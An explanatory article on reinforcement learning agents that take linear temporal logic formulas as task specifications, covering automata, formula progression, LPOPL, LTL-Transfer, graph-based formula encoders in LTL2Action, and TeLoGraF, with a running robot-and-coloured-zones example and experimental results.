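# Specification-conditioned policies and zero-shot composition of logical tasks

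## What does it mean to give a trained agent a formula as its task?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Usually the reward encodes a single task, so a new task needs a new reward and another round of training. One way to avoid this is to write tasks in a formal language and build an agent that accepts any task in that language. The language is most often linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which engineers use to state how a system must behave over time.

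A formula supplies the reward, because a program can check whether a run of the agent satisfies it. It also determines what remains to be done at every moment of the run.

### The environment and the agent

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, a discount factor γ (usually just below 1, so later rewards count for less) and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

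A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Its value function is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

A Q-function, Q^π(s, a), gives the expected return for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. An agent with a good Q-function can act by choosing the action with the highest value in each state, so stored Q-functions can serve as reusable skills.

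### Propositions and temporal operators

A robot's state may consist of dozens of distances and speeds, which would be awkward to use when writing tasks. LTL formulas instead use propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state, such as "the robot is in the green zone". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. A run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … therefore gives a sequence of label sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula is either true or false of that sequence.

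| Written | Read as | True at the current step when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false now |
| p ∧ q | p and q | both are true now |
| p ∨ q | p or q | at least one is true now |
| X p | next p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

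F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F ¬p. "Until" is stricter in LTL than in everyday English, because a run in which q never happens does not satisfy p U q, no matter how long p holds.

Most of the expressive power comes from nesting the operators. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives examples for a robot among coloured zones. F G green means "reach a green zone and stay there for good". G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬yellow means "keep returning to blue and to green forever, and never touch yellow".

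### A running example

Take the same robot and the task "avoid yellow until you reach green, then eventually reach blue". With y, g and b for the three colours, the formula is

¬y U (g ∧ F b)

Because F b is inside the bracket with g, the requirement to reach blue starts when the agent reaches green, and an earlier visit to blue does not count. The ban on yellow ends at the same moment. The English sentence is somewhat ambiguous about when the ban ends, and a user who wants it to last until blue would write ¬y U (g ∧ (¬y U b)) instead.

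Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, a finite set of states with labelled transitions that tracks progress on the task. Assume for simplicity that zones never overlap. The automaton for the running example then has four states:

- *Start*: the robot has not yet reached green. A green label leads to *Halfway* and a yellow label to *Failed*. Any other label, blue included, changes nothing.
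- *Halfway*: the robot has reached green and still needs blue. A blue label leads to *Done*. Any other label, yellow included, changes nothing.
- *Done* and *Failed*: no transition leads out of either.

Suppose the robot crosses blue, green, yellow and blue in that order. The automaton stays in *Start* at the first blue, moves to *Halfway* at green, stays there at yellow, and reaches *Done* at the second blue.

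This formula is co-safe, meaning that every run that satisfies it does so within finitely many steps. "Keep returning to blue forever" is not co-safe, because finitely many steps can't determine whether a run satisfies it. For such tasks researchers use Büchi automata, which accept a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. This rule also works for the running example, since a run that enters *Done* stays there and so visits it infinitely often.

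### Why the robot needs memory

When the robot is on bare floor with a yellow zone directly between it and a blue one, the right action depends on whether it has already been to green. Driving straight through yellow is the quickest way to finish if it has, but fails the task if it has not. The robot's sensor readings are the same in both cases, so no policy that uses only the current state can be right in both. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grid world in which the agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and then a door while avoiding lava. A picture of the grid shows where the agent is, but not which items it has already visited.

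An agent could in principle base its actions on the entire history of the run, but Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that this makes learning considerably more complex in practice. The agent can instead use the automaton's current state q as its memory. This state summarises everything about the past that matters for the task, so a policy that conditions only on the pair (s, q), written π(a | s, q), is enough.

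The resulting decision process is called the product of the MDP and the automaton. Its states are the pairs (s, q). The environment's transition probabilities determine how s changes, and the labels determine how q changes. From q, the automaton moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s)), where δ is its transition function. A reward for reaching *Done* now depends only on the current pair and its successor, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply again. As Jackermeier and Abate point out, nobody has to construct the whole product. A program keeps track of the current q and updates it after each step.

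*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides the same memory through formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what remains to be done. Their agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true for certain, −1 when it becomes false for certain, and 0 at every other step.

### One policy for many formulas

The satisfaction probability of a formula φ under a policy is the chance that a run of the policy satisfies φ. Work on single tasks fixes φ and maximises this probability. Fixing φ also fixes the automaton, so one can even train a separate sub-policy for each of its states. But the result is specific to that formula. Abate and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must be retrained when the items it has to collect change.

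The multitask version replaces the single formula by a distribution D over formulas and looks for one policy that takes the formula as an input:

maximise, over π, the expected value over φ drawn from D of Pr(π given φ satisfies φ)

Training a separate policy for each formula is impractical because there can be too many formulas. One of the task families in *LTL2Action* contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ distinct tasks. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that training sub-policies for individual automaton states does not help either, because a new formula brings states for which no sub-policy exists. The policy needs a description of its progress through the task that is still meaningful for tasks outside its training set.

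This objective is an average, so a policy can score well and still fail on formulas that D rarely produces. Most training methods also do not maximise it directly, because they discount. Jackermeier and Abate discount every time step to encourage efficient behaviour, and accept that this may slightly reduce the probability of satisfaction. For example, at γ = 0.998, the value Vaezipoor and colleagues used for their robot, success at step 200 counts for 0.67 and success at step 300 for 0.55. If failure carries no penalty, a policy that finishes at step 200 in 85% of runs gets a higher discounted score than one that always finishes at step 300.

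Zero-shot performance means carrying out a new task with no further training on it. The definition that Abate and colleagues use lets a program process the new formula without limit before and during the run, for instance by translating it into an automaton, but the agent gets no practice on the task in the environment. Usually the environment and the list of propositions also stay the same, so a new task is a new formula built from familiar propositions.

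### Two routes to a new task

Researchers have taken two routes to zero-shot performance. The first, *conditioning*, trains one network on random tasks, with a representation of the specification as an extra input. At test time the user supplies a new formula and the network acts on it. This works only if what the network learned in training carries over to the new task, and the evidence that it does is mostly experimental.

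In *composition*, an agent learns a separate value function for each of a few basic tasks, stores them, and combines them by arithmetic when a new task arrives. With the method in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020), a robot with stored value functions for "end in a green zone" and "end in a blue zone" gets one for "end in a green or a blue zone" by taking the larger of the two values for each action. The proof that such combinations are optimal assumes that all tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, and that their rewards differ only at the goal states.

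"Or", "and" and "not" don't specify order, so composition alone cannot express the running example. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) describes a later extension, skill machines, that adds order. Skill machines use a finite-state machine to switch from one combination to the next as the labels change, so both routes use an automaton.

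### LetterWorld and ZoneEnv

Much of the experimental evidence for conditioning comes from two small simulated worlds that Vaezipoor and colleagues used in 2021. The descriptions here follow the current versions in *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite that reimplements six methods in a common framework.

LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each placed in two random cells that change every episode. Each letter is a proposition that is true while the agent stands on it. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move off one edge brings it back on the opposite side. It observes the entire grid, centred on its own position. The program keeps only layouts in which the agent can reach every cell without crossing a letter, so that tasks with forbidden letters remain solvable. In the original version, an episode lasts at most 75 steps.

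The running example is set in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot moves on a square floor 6.6 metres across. The floor has eight circular zones of radius 0.4 metres, two in each of four colours, and the colours are the propositions. The robot has continuous control over its forward force and turning speed. It senses its own motion and, for each colour, how near the closest zone is in each of 16 directions. The zones and robot start at random positions in every episode, and the original time limit is 1,000 steps. Reaching a zone is therefore a control problem in itself, unlike in LetterWorld, where moving is trivial and the task is the hard part.

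In both worlds at most one proposition is true at a time, because letters never share a cell and zones never overlap. This makes the tasks easier than LTL in general, because a formula that requires two propositions to be true at once can never be satisfied. The warehouse environment in *Jaxolotl*, where a robot can be in a region while carrying a vase and a crate, allows 16 combinations of five propositions. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) extends the older worlds in other ways. Its LetterWorld can restrict how far the agent sees, and its ZoneEnv adds a wheeled car and a four-legged robot, camera images in place of distance readings, and zones that move and may temporarily overlap.

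### The assumption of correct labels

Nearly all of this work assumes that the labelling function is known and never wrong. Vaezipoor and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In *SpecRLBench*, the simulator computes the labels from the true positions of the robot and zones. Jackermeier and colleagues list an accurate labelling function with privileged access to the state as a requirement of every method in *Jaxolotl*. A physical robot would have to infer from its sensors whether it is in the green zone, and would sometimes be wrong.

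A single perception error can spoil the rest of a run. If the robot in the running example mistakes a patch of bare floor for the green zone, the automaton moves to *Halfway*, the ban on yellow ends, and nothing sends the robot back to look for the real green zone. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a mining robot that must bring gold to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one pyrite cell, the robot estimates a 0.6 chance of gold. If it treats that estimate as a "yes", the automaton advances and the error carries over into every later automaton state.

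Keeping probabilities instead of rounding does not remove the problem, because repeated estimates for the same cell share an error. Suppose the estimate for a worthless cell is 0.3 and the robot digs there ten times. A method that treats each dig as an independent chance calculates a 97% probability that the robot has gold.

A few researchers have started to drop the assumption. Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns the task automaton from noisy labels and reports results comparable to those with handcrafted automata. Pannacci and colleagues call known labels unrealistic, and train a network to recognise the propositions from images alongside a policy for many formulas. Their agent performs as well or nearly as well as one given the true labels, in tests limited to two simulated worlds and to co-safe tasks where exactly one proposition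 is true at each step.

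## How does rewriting a formula let one agent learn many tasks?

Formula progression tracks a task without an automaton by rewriting the formula after each step to describe what remains to be done. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, used this to speed up a planner, which kept a formula describing sensible plans and dropped any partial plan whose formula had become false. The same rules are also useful for teaching one agent many tasks, because different tasks often reduce to the same formula once the agent has done part of each.

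### The progression rules

Write prog(σ, φ) for what remains of the formula φ after a step with label set σ. Each operator has its own rule:

| Formula | What remains after a step with labels σ |
|---|---|
| p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prog(σ, φ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | prog(σ, φ₁) ∧ prog(σ, φ₂) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | prog(σ, φ₁) ∨ prog(σ, φ₂) |
| X φ | φ |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | prog(σ, φ₂) ∨ (prog(σ, φ₁) ∧ (φ₁ U φ₂)) |

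The last rule covers the two ways to satisfy "φ₁ until φ₂". Either φ₂ holds now, or φ₁ holds now and the whole formula holds from the next step on. It follows that F φ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ, and G φ becomes prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ. The program also simplifies formulas as it runs, for instance by replacing "true ∧ φ" with φ and "false ∧ φ" with false.

Let φ now be the running example, ¬y U (g ∧ F b). The until rule gives prog(σ, φ) = prog(σ, g ∧ F b) ∨ (prog(σ, ¬y) ∧ φ).

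- On bare floor, g is false, so the first part is false. ¬y leaves true. The result is false ∨ (true ∧ φ), which is φ again.
- In a yellow zone, the first part is still false and ¬y now leaves false. The result is false, and the task has failed.
- In a green zone, g leaves true and F b leaves F b, so the first part is F b. ¬y leaves true. The result is F b ∨ φ.

The program can simplify the last result, "F b or φ", to F b, because every run that satisfies φ reaches blue at some point and so also satisfies F b. Reaching a blue zone later turns F b into true. The four formulas φ, F b, true and false match the four automaton states *Start*, *Halfway*, *Done* and *Failed*.

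### Why the remaining formula is enough memory

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that a run satisfies φ from a given step onwards exactly when it satisfies the progressed formula from the next step onwards. Applying this repeatedly shows that the past of a run affects its success only through the remaining formula.

Suppose two robots stand on the same spot. One went to blue and then green, and the other went straight to green. Both still have to satisfy F b. The environment will respond to them in the same way, and any continuation that finishes the task for one finishes it for the other at the same moment, so the same action is best for both.

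Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) formally prove this argument for co-safe tasks in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*. They build a product MDP that uses the remaining formula ψ in place of the automaton state and gives a reward of 1 on the step when ψ becomes true. An optimal policy for this MDP does as well as any policy that can use the whole history. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove a similar result for a single policy that must handle a distribution of formulas.

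### LPOPL, step by step

Toro Icarte and colleagues call their method LPOPL, for "LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning". It works as follows:

1. A program collects every formula that can come up. It progresses each training task through every possible label set, adds any new formula other than true and false, and repeats until nothing new appears. The resulting set is the closure of the training tasks.
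2. Each formula ψ in the closure gets its own Q-function, Q_ψ(s, a).
3. The program picks a training task and starts an episode. It goes through the tasks in a fixed order and moves on when the agent succeeds often enough at the current one.
4. At each step the agent uses the Q-function of whatever remains of its task. It usually takes the action with the highest value, and sometimes a random one in order to explore.
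5. After each step the program updates every Q-function in the closure, including those for tasks that the agent is not attempting.

For step 5, suppose action a took the agent from s to s′. The program progresses each ψ through the labels of s′ to get ψ′, and moves Q_ψ(s, a) some way towards a target:

- 1 if ψ′ is true
- 0 if ψ′ is false, or if s′ is a dead end in which ψ′ is not true
- γ max over a′ of Q_ψ′(s′, a′) otherwise

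This works because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of one way of acting from experience gathered by acting in another. The program must also know the labelling function, which lets it compute the reward that any other formula would have given for the same step. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives only the reward for its current task.

### Two tasks with a common remainder

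The running example and a second task, "reach yellow, then blue", or F (y ∧ F b), both reduce to F b once the robot has done the first part, so the closure contains three formulas. The table gives the targets for a single step, where "own value" means γ times the best value of the same Q-function at s′.

| The step leads into | Target for ¬y U (g ∧ F b) | Target for F (y ∧ F b) | Target for F b |
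|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | own value | own value | own value |
| Green | γ max Q for F b | own value | own value |
| Yellow | 0 | γ max Q for F b | own value |
| Blue | own value | own value | 1 |

Driving into yellow fails the first task and advances the second, and the robot learns both from the same move. Practice at reaching blue also helps it learn the running example. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot already values F b at 0.8 from a position just inside a green zone. The first time it drives into that zone, the target for the running example is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if the robot has never completed that task.

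*Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (2023) later reused this method. The agent practises one given task, and a program automatically generates other tasks and uses the same steps to train the agent on them.

With tabular Q-functions, LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every training task as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent doesn't have to try every action under every formula, because each step updates the Q-functions for all the formulas. Replacing the tables with neural networks makes harder problems feasible, but convergence to an optimal policy is no longer guaranteed.

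### The 2018 experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LPOPL, with small neural networks as Q-functions, in a Minecraft-like grid. The agent had ten tasks, such as making a bed by getting wood, using the toolshed, getting grass and using the workbench. They compared it with three other methods:

- DQN-L trains one network per task, which takes the state and the remaining formula as input.
- HRL-E learns one skill per proposition, such as "get wood", and a controller that chooses between the skills.
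- HRL-L is HRL-E restricted to skills that can advance the formula.

The last two can settle on poor routes. A "go to green" skill takes the agent to the nearest green zone, even if another is only slightly further away and right next to blue. LPOPL avoids this because its value for the first part of a task includes the value of what comes after. To measure the difference, the researchers ran each method three times on each of five random maps and five "adversarial" ones. They chose the adversarial maps from 1,000 candidates, picking those where taking the best route to each item separately is least efficient overall.

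In the first experiment, every task was a fixed sequence. LPOPL reached the optimal reward on all ten tasks, while HRL-L converged to a lower reward, most clearly on the adversarial maps. LPOPL had to learn 27 Q-functions and HRL-L only 8 skills, but the two improved at a similar rate early on.

The second experiment dropped unnecessary ordering, so the agent could collect the grass for the bed before or after the wood. LPOPL now had 34 Q-functions, while HRL-L had 8 skills and 10 controllers. The results were much the same as in the first experiment. The best achievable reward was 8% higher than with fixed sequences, because the agent could choose the shorter order. In the third experiment, the agent also had to be in a shelter at night. This made the tasks considerably harder, but LPOPL still did best.

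All three experiments tested the agent on the tasks and map it had trained on, so the results show only how well it learns tasks it practises. The researchers leave open whether LPOPL would keep its lead in more complex environments.

### How fast the closure grows

Some simple-looking tasks have a very large closure. "Visit ten places in any order" is F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀, and any non-empty subset of the ten visits may remain at some point. The closure therefore has 1,023 formulas, each with its own Q-function to update at every step. Visiting the ten places in a fixed order needs only ten formulas.

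Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that the number can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but say this did not happen in their experience. They suggest running the updates in parallel or updating only a sample of the Q-functions at each step. For LTL in general, *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (2018) gives an upper bound of 2^(2^n), where n is the number of subformulas that progression can recombine. The bound is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5, though most formulas stay far below it.

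### Equivalent formulas that look different

How much the tasks share depends on how well the program simplifies formulas. Suppose it does not use the fact that the running example φ implies F b. Then φ becomes F b ∨ φ after green, and the second task becomes F b ∨ F (y ∧ F b) after yellow. Both mean "reach blue", but they are written differently, so LPOPL trains a separate Q-function for each. If the robot touches yellow after green, F b ∨ φ becomes F b, which has a third Q-function. The closure now has five formulas instead of three, and the robot has to learn three times how to reach blue.

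A common partial remedy is to treat each temporal subformula as an opaque yes-or-no variable and merge formulas with the same truth table, such as F b ∨ F b and F b. However, *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) notes that equivalent formulas can fail this test. For example, if φ is a different temporal subformula that implies F b, then F b ∨ φ is equivalent to F b, but the test doesn't merge them because it treats φ and F b as unrelated variables.

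Bacchus and Kabanza left such reasoning out on purpose. Progressing a formula without quantifiers takes time proportional to its length, whereas deciding whether an LTL formula is always true is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for it. Without this reasoning, progression fails to detect some impossible tasks. For example, if φ can never be true, F φ progresses to itself forever. Vaezipoor and colleagues compromise by simplifying the formula after each step with Spot, a software library for LTL and automata.

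### Why the reward covers only co-safe tasks

The progression rules apply to all of LTL, but a reward for reaching "true" does not work for every formula. For example, G F b means "keep returning to blue forever". In a blue zone, F b becomes true and G F b remains. Anywhere else, the result is F b ∧ G F b, which is equivalent to G F b. The formula's meaning never changes, so a robot that visits blue every minute and one that never moves both get a reward of 0 forever.

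A penalty for reaching "false" helps with some tasks. G ¬y, "never touch yellow", can become false but never true, so the robot can at least learn what to avoid from a reward of −1. The penalty doesn't help with G F b. Pannacci and colleagues define these rewards by good prefixes, which are finite runs after which success is certain, and bad prefixes, after which failure is certain. G F b has neither, because no finite run determines whether the task succeeds.

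Toro Icarte and colleagues seem too optimistic, at least about the reward, when they list arbitrary LTL formulas among the "trivial extensions" of their method. Abate and colleagues point out that general LTL tasks require a program to track something besides the progressed formula, such as each completed return to blue, and they use an automaton for this.

### New tasks outside the closure

LPOPL can carry out a new task without further training only if the task's formula is in the closure. A robot trained on the two tasks above can also do F b. It has no Q-function for F (g ∧ F b), "reach green, then blue", although its policy for the running example would complete this task, since the running example is the same task with an added ban on yellow.

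In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained LPOPL on 50 formulas in a 19 × 19 grid and tested it on new ones. It did worse than an agent that chose random actions for 500 steps, because LPOPL does not attempt tasks outside its closure.

LTL-Transfer splits LPOPL's learned policies into smaller skills of the form "keep one condition true until another becomes true". To find out what each policy can be used for, it runs the policy repeatedly from every cell and records which automaton transitions the policy triggers. For a new task, it builds the automaton, deletes every transition for which it has no safe skill, and follows a remaining path to success. The skill "avoid yellow until green" can therefore be reused for a task that only requires reaching green, but a skill that reaches green without regard to yellow can't be used for the running example, because the agent might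 cross yellow on the way.

After training on 50 formulas, LTL-Transfer completed more than 90% of 500 new ones. It never violated a constraint in a way that made the task impossible to complete, and it stopped when it had no safe skill left. Tasks with strict ordering, where the agent must not visit one place before another, were the hardest. Like LPOPL, LTL-Transfer selects from a fixed set of learned policies, whereas LTL2Action trains one network that takes the remaining formula as input.

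## How can a neural network act on a formula it has never seen?

A neural network usually takes a fixed number of inputs, but formulas can have any length. LTL2Action and many later methods therefore use a separate network, the encoder, to turn the remaining formula into a fixed-length vector, called its embedding. The policy takes this embedding as input alongside the agent's observation. Success on a new formula depends largely on whether the encoder produces a useful embedding for it.

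### Sequences and syntax trees

The simplest approach treats a formula as a sequence of tokens. In prefix notation, where each operator comes before its operands, the running example ¬y U (g ∧ F b) becomes U ¬ y ∧ g F b. Each of the seven tokens is represented by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position assigned to that symbol and 0 everywhere else. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM or a GRU, processes the tokens in order and updates a hidden vector after each one. The last hidden vector is the formula's embedding. The network has to learn from the order of the tokens which operands belong to which operator.

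A syntax tree shows this directly:

```
      U
    /   \
   ¬     ∧
   |    / \
   y   g   F
           |
           b
```

*Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (Hashimoto et al., 2022) compared the two approaches on a simulated wheeled robot. The tasks were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes real-valued quantities such as positions and puts time limits on its operators. For example, F_[0,10] green means "reach green within 10 steps". The sequence encoder succeeded on 62% of test tasks, compared with 89% for a graph network and 92% for a tree-structured LSTM, which works upwards from the leaves. The sequence encoder had trouble distinguishing "(A or B) and C" from "A or (B and C)".

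Trees did not always have an advantage, though. When the researchers added attention, which gives the controller access to the vectors for individual symbols, the sequence encoder rose to 91% and the graph network fell to 70%. They also trained only on tasks with three regions and tested on tasks with one. The sequence encoder with attention solved all of these, but the tree-structured one solved only 32%. A new formula can therefore be hard even if it is simpler than everything in the training set.

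### A network assembled from the formula

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, built the policy from recurrent modules, one for each operator and proposition, connected to match the structure of the formula. The running example would need seven modules, one for each node of the tree. A new formula reuses the trained modules in a new arrangement. The agent followed unseen formulas in a symbolic domain, where it had to produce an acceptable sequence of letters, and in a Minecraft-like world.

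The method does not rewrite the formula as the agent makes progress, so the recurrent modules also have to remember what the agent has done. Vaezipoor and colleagues argue that this makes learning harder than necessary, because rewriting the formula, known as progression, would track this for them. They also point out that Kuo's modules depend on the environment, so they cannot be pretrained on formulas alone.

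### The graph encoder in LTL2Action

LTL2Action uses the same encoder for every formula. A program builds the syntax tree of the remaining formula and treats it as a graph, with edges pointing from each subformula to its parent operator. There are four types of edge:

- from the operand of a one-place operator, such as ¬ or F
- from the left operand of a two-place operator, such as U or ∧
- from the right operand of a two-place operator
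- from each node to itself

Every node starts with the one-hot vector of its symbol. The encoder then updates all the nodes at once, several times in a row, using a relational graph convolutional network:

x_v^(t+1) = σ( Σ_r Σ_{u ∈ N_r(v)} (1 / |N_r(v)|) W_r x_u^(t) )

Here x_v^(t) is the vector of node v after t updates, N_r(v) is the set of nodes with an edge of type r into v, W_r is a learned matrix for that edge type, and σ is a non-linear function (tanh in the experiments). A node in a syntax tree has at most one incoming edge of each type, so the formula is simpler in practice. For the root of the running example it becomes

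x_U^(t+1) = σ( W_self x_U^(t) + W_left x_¬^(t) + W_right x_∧^(t) )

Information about b reaches the F node after one update, the ∧ node after two and the root after three. After eight updates, the root's vector of 32 numbers is the embedding of the whole formula. (The implementation also attaches each node's original one-hot vector before every update.)

The same four matrices work for a tree of any size or shape, so the encoder can process a formula it has never seen. Information only flows up the tree, so the F node in "F b" gets the same vector whatever formula surrounds it. The encoder can therefore reuse what it learns about a subformula in one task when that subformula appears in another. The embedding of a new combination may still not be useful.

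Eight updates also limit how far ahead the agent can look. In a sequence such as F (a ∧ F (c ∧ F d)), each further letter is two edges deeper in the tree, so the root receives information about at most the first four letters, and the agent cannot consider the fifth when choosing its route. Vaezipoor and colleagues saw no harm from this limit in their tests. Progression removes finished parts and brings later ones closer to the root, and the parts near the root usually matter most for the next action.

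A second network processes the observation, and a third takes both resulting vectors and outputs the action probabilities. The researchers trained all three together with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave the agent a new random formula in each episode. The encoder's only training signal was a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure.

### Learning what the operators mean

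The progression program applies the rules of LTL, but to an untrained encoder, F and U are arbitrary symbols. The encoder has to learn from rewards that "F b" calls for approaching blue and "¬y U g" calls for avoiding yellow.

It can only learn this for operators that occur in training. Vaezipoor and colleagues used two task families:

- *Partially-ordered tasks* combine several sequences that the agent can work on in parallel, such as "C, A, B in that order, and D, A in that order". They use "eventually", "and" and "or".
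- *Avoidance tasks* combine sequences such as ¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j)), meaning "avoid a until k, then avoid h until j". They use "not", "until" and "and".

Neither family contains "next" or "always", so there is no reason to expect an agent trained on them to respond correctly to G ¬y. The running example also falls outside both families, because it mixes "until" with "eventually".

Learning the operators and the environment at the same time is slow, so the researchers pretrained the encoder in an artificial environment called LTLBootcamp. It has a single state and one action per proposition, and choosing an action makes that proposition true for one step. The agent has to make the formula true in as few steps as possible. In the running example, the best choice is g and then b, while choosing y first fails the task. The agent can concentrate on the logic because it has nothing to navigate. Training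 in the real environment then starts from the pretrained encoder. Pretraining sped up learning in LetterWorld for both the graph encoder and a GRU. Researchers still have to choose a training distribution, because pretraining uses the same formulas as the real task.

### The original LTL2Action experiments

Vaezipoor and colleagues compared the graph encoder with a GRU that received the progressed formula, a GRU that received the original formula throughout, and a myopic policy. The myopic policy has no formula encoder. Instead, a program labels each proposition for it according to whether making that proposition true now would advance the task, have no effect or ruin it. At the start of the running example, green would be labeled "advance", blue "no effect" and yellow "ruin".

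The table gives each method's average total reward in LetterWorld over 30 trained agents. "Familiar" tasks come from the training distribution, but most of the formulas are new. For avoidance, training used one or two parallel sequences of up to three steps, and the larger tests used one sequence of six steps or three sequences of two. For partially-ordered tasks, training used up to four sequences of up to five steps, and the larger tests used sequences of 15 steps or 12 parallel sequences.

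| Method | Avoidance: familiar | Longer | More parallel | Partially ordered: familiar | Longer | More parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GRU with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| GRU without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

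The graph encoder outperforms the GRU most clearly on longer sequences. It has no such advantage on three parallel avoidance sequences, where every method did much worse than on familiar tasks. If no run timed out, a reward of 0.64 would mean that 82% of runs succeeded and 18% failed. The researchers note that this test is particularly difficult because training never included more than two parallel sequences.

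On familiar avoidance tasks, progression made a bigger difference than the choice of encoder. Adding progression to the GRU raised the reward from 0.32 to 0.89, and replacing the GRU with a graph encoder added another 0.09.

The myopic policy also succeeded on every familiar partially-ordered task, as the graph encoder did, but it was slower. Its discounted return was 0.40, against 0.47 for the graph encoder. At the discount factor of 0.94, this is like finishing at step 15 instead of step 12. In ZoneEnv, the graph agents solved almost all tasks, while the myopic policy and the GRU without progression often ran out of time. These tasks had at most two steps, because on longer ones the agent succeeded too rarely to learn.

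One-hot vectors also prevent the agent from using new propositions, since a new symbol has no trained position. In a small additional experiment, the researchers gave each letter a random vector of three numbers and used that vector both in the formula and on the grid. After training on 12 letters, the agent scored 0.61 on two-step avoidance tasks with 12 new letters, compared with −0.37 for random actions. It had apparently learned to match a vector in the formula to the same vector on the grid.

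### TeLoGraF: from a formula to a whole trajectory

*TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) also encodes the syntax tree with a graph network, but for STL. The model learns from example trajectories instead of rewards. Because it plans the entire trajectory at once, it doesn't have to rewrite the formula during the run.

Each node of the tree has eight numbers: the type of operator or object, the start and end of its time interval, the object's three coordinates and size, and a marker for the left side of "until". These numbers describe a region by its position and size instead of a named symbol, so a user can specify a goal at a new location without adding to the vocabulary.

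The model generates trajectories by flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into data. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a specification and a trajectory X₁ that satisfies it.
2. Draw a random trajectory X₀ of pure noise and a number t between 0 and 1.
3. Mix them into X_t = tX₁ + (1 − t)X₀.
4. Train the network to predict the direction X₁ − X₀ from X_t, t, the robot's starting state and the embedding of the specification.

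To plan for a new specification, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in 100 small steps.

Meng and Fan generated 200,000 specifications and 400,000 trajectories across five simulated environments: a simple moving point, a car, a point in a maze, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot arm. The specifications followed four templates: a single goal, a choice of goals, a strict sequence, and a partial order. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the data. In testing, the model generated 1,024 trajectories for each specification, and a program kept the one with the highest STL score, which measures how well a trajectory satisfies the specification.

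In the car environment, 97% of the selected trajectories satisfied their specification when it came from the training set, but only 45% did when it was new. The gap is large given that the new specifications came from the same templates and the program could choose the best of 1,024 attempts. Results were best in the mazes, possibly because the layout limits the trajectories the model has to learn. In the other three environments, all the encoders did fairly poorly on everything except single-goal tasks.

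The main advantage is speed. In the car environment, a version with 10 steps did about as well as one with 100. For the robot arm, it was about 124 times faster than a gradient-based planner and 61 times faster than a sampling-based one, and it satisfied more specifications than either.

Sequence encoders also reached nearly 100% on the training specifications, but they did worse than graph and tree encoders on new ones. The difference came mostly from tasks that involve ordering. High training performance is therefore a poor predictor of which encoder will generalize.

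### Equivalent formulas with different embeddings

An encoder works on the written form of a formula, so two formulas with the same meaning can get different embeddings. LTL2Action uses separate matrices for left and right operands. The order of operands changes the meaning of "until" but not of "and" or "or", yet the encoder uses separate matrices for all three. Unless training happens to make the two matrices behave alike, g ∧ F b and F b ∧ g get different vectors, and the agent may act differently on them. TeLoGraF avoids this particular problem by marking the left operand only for "until".

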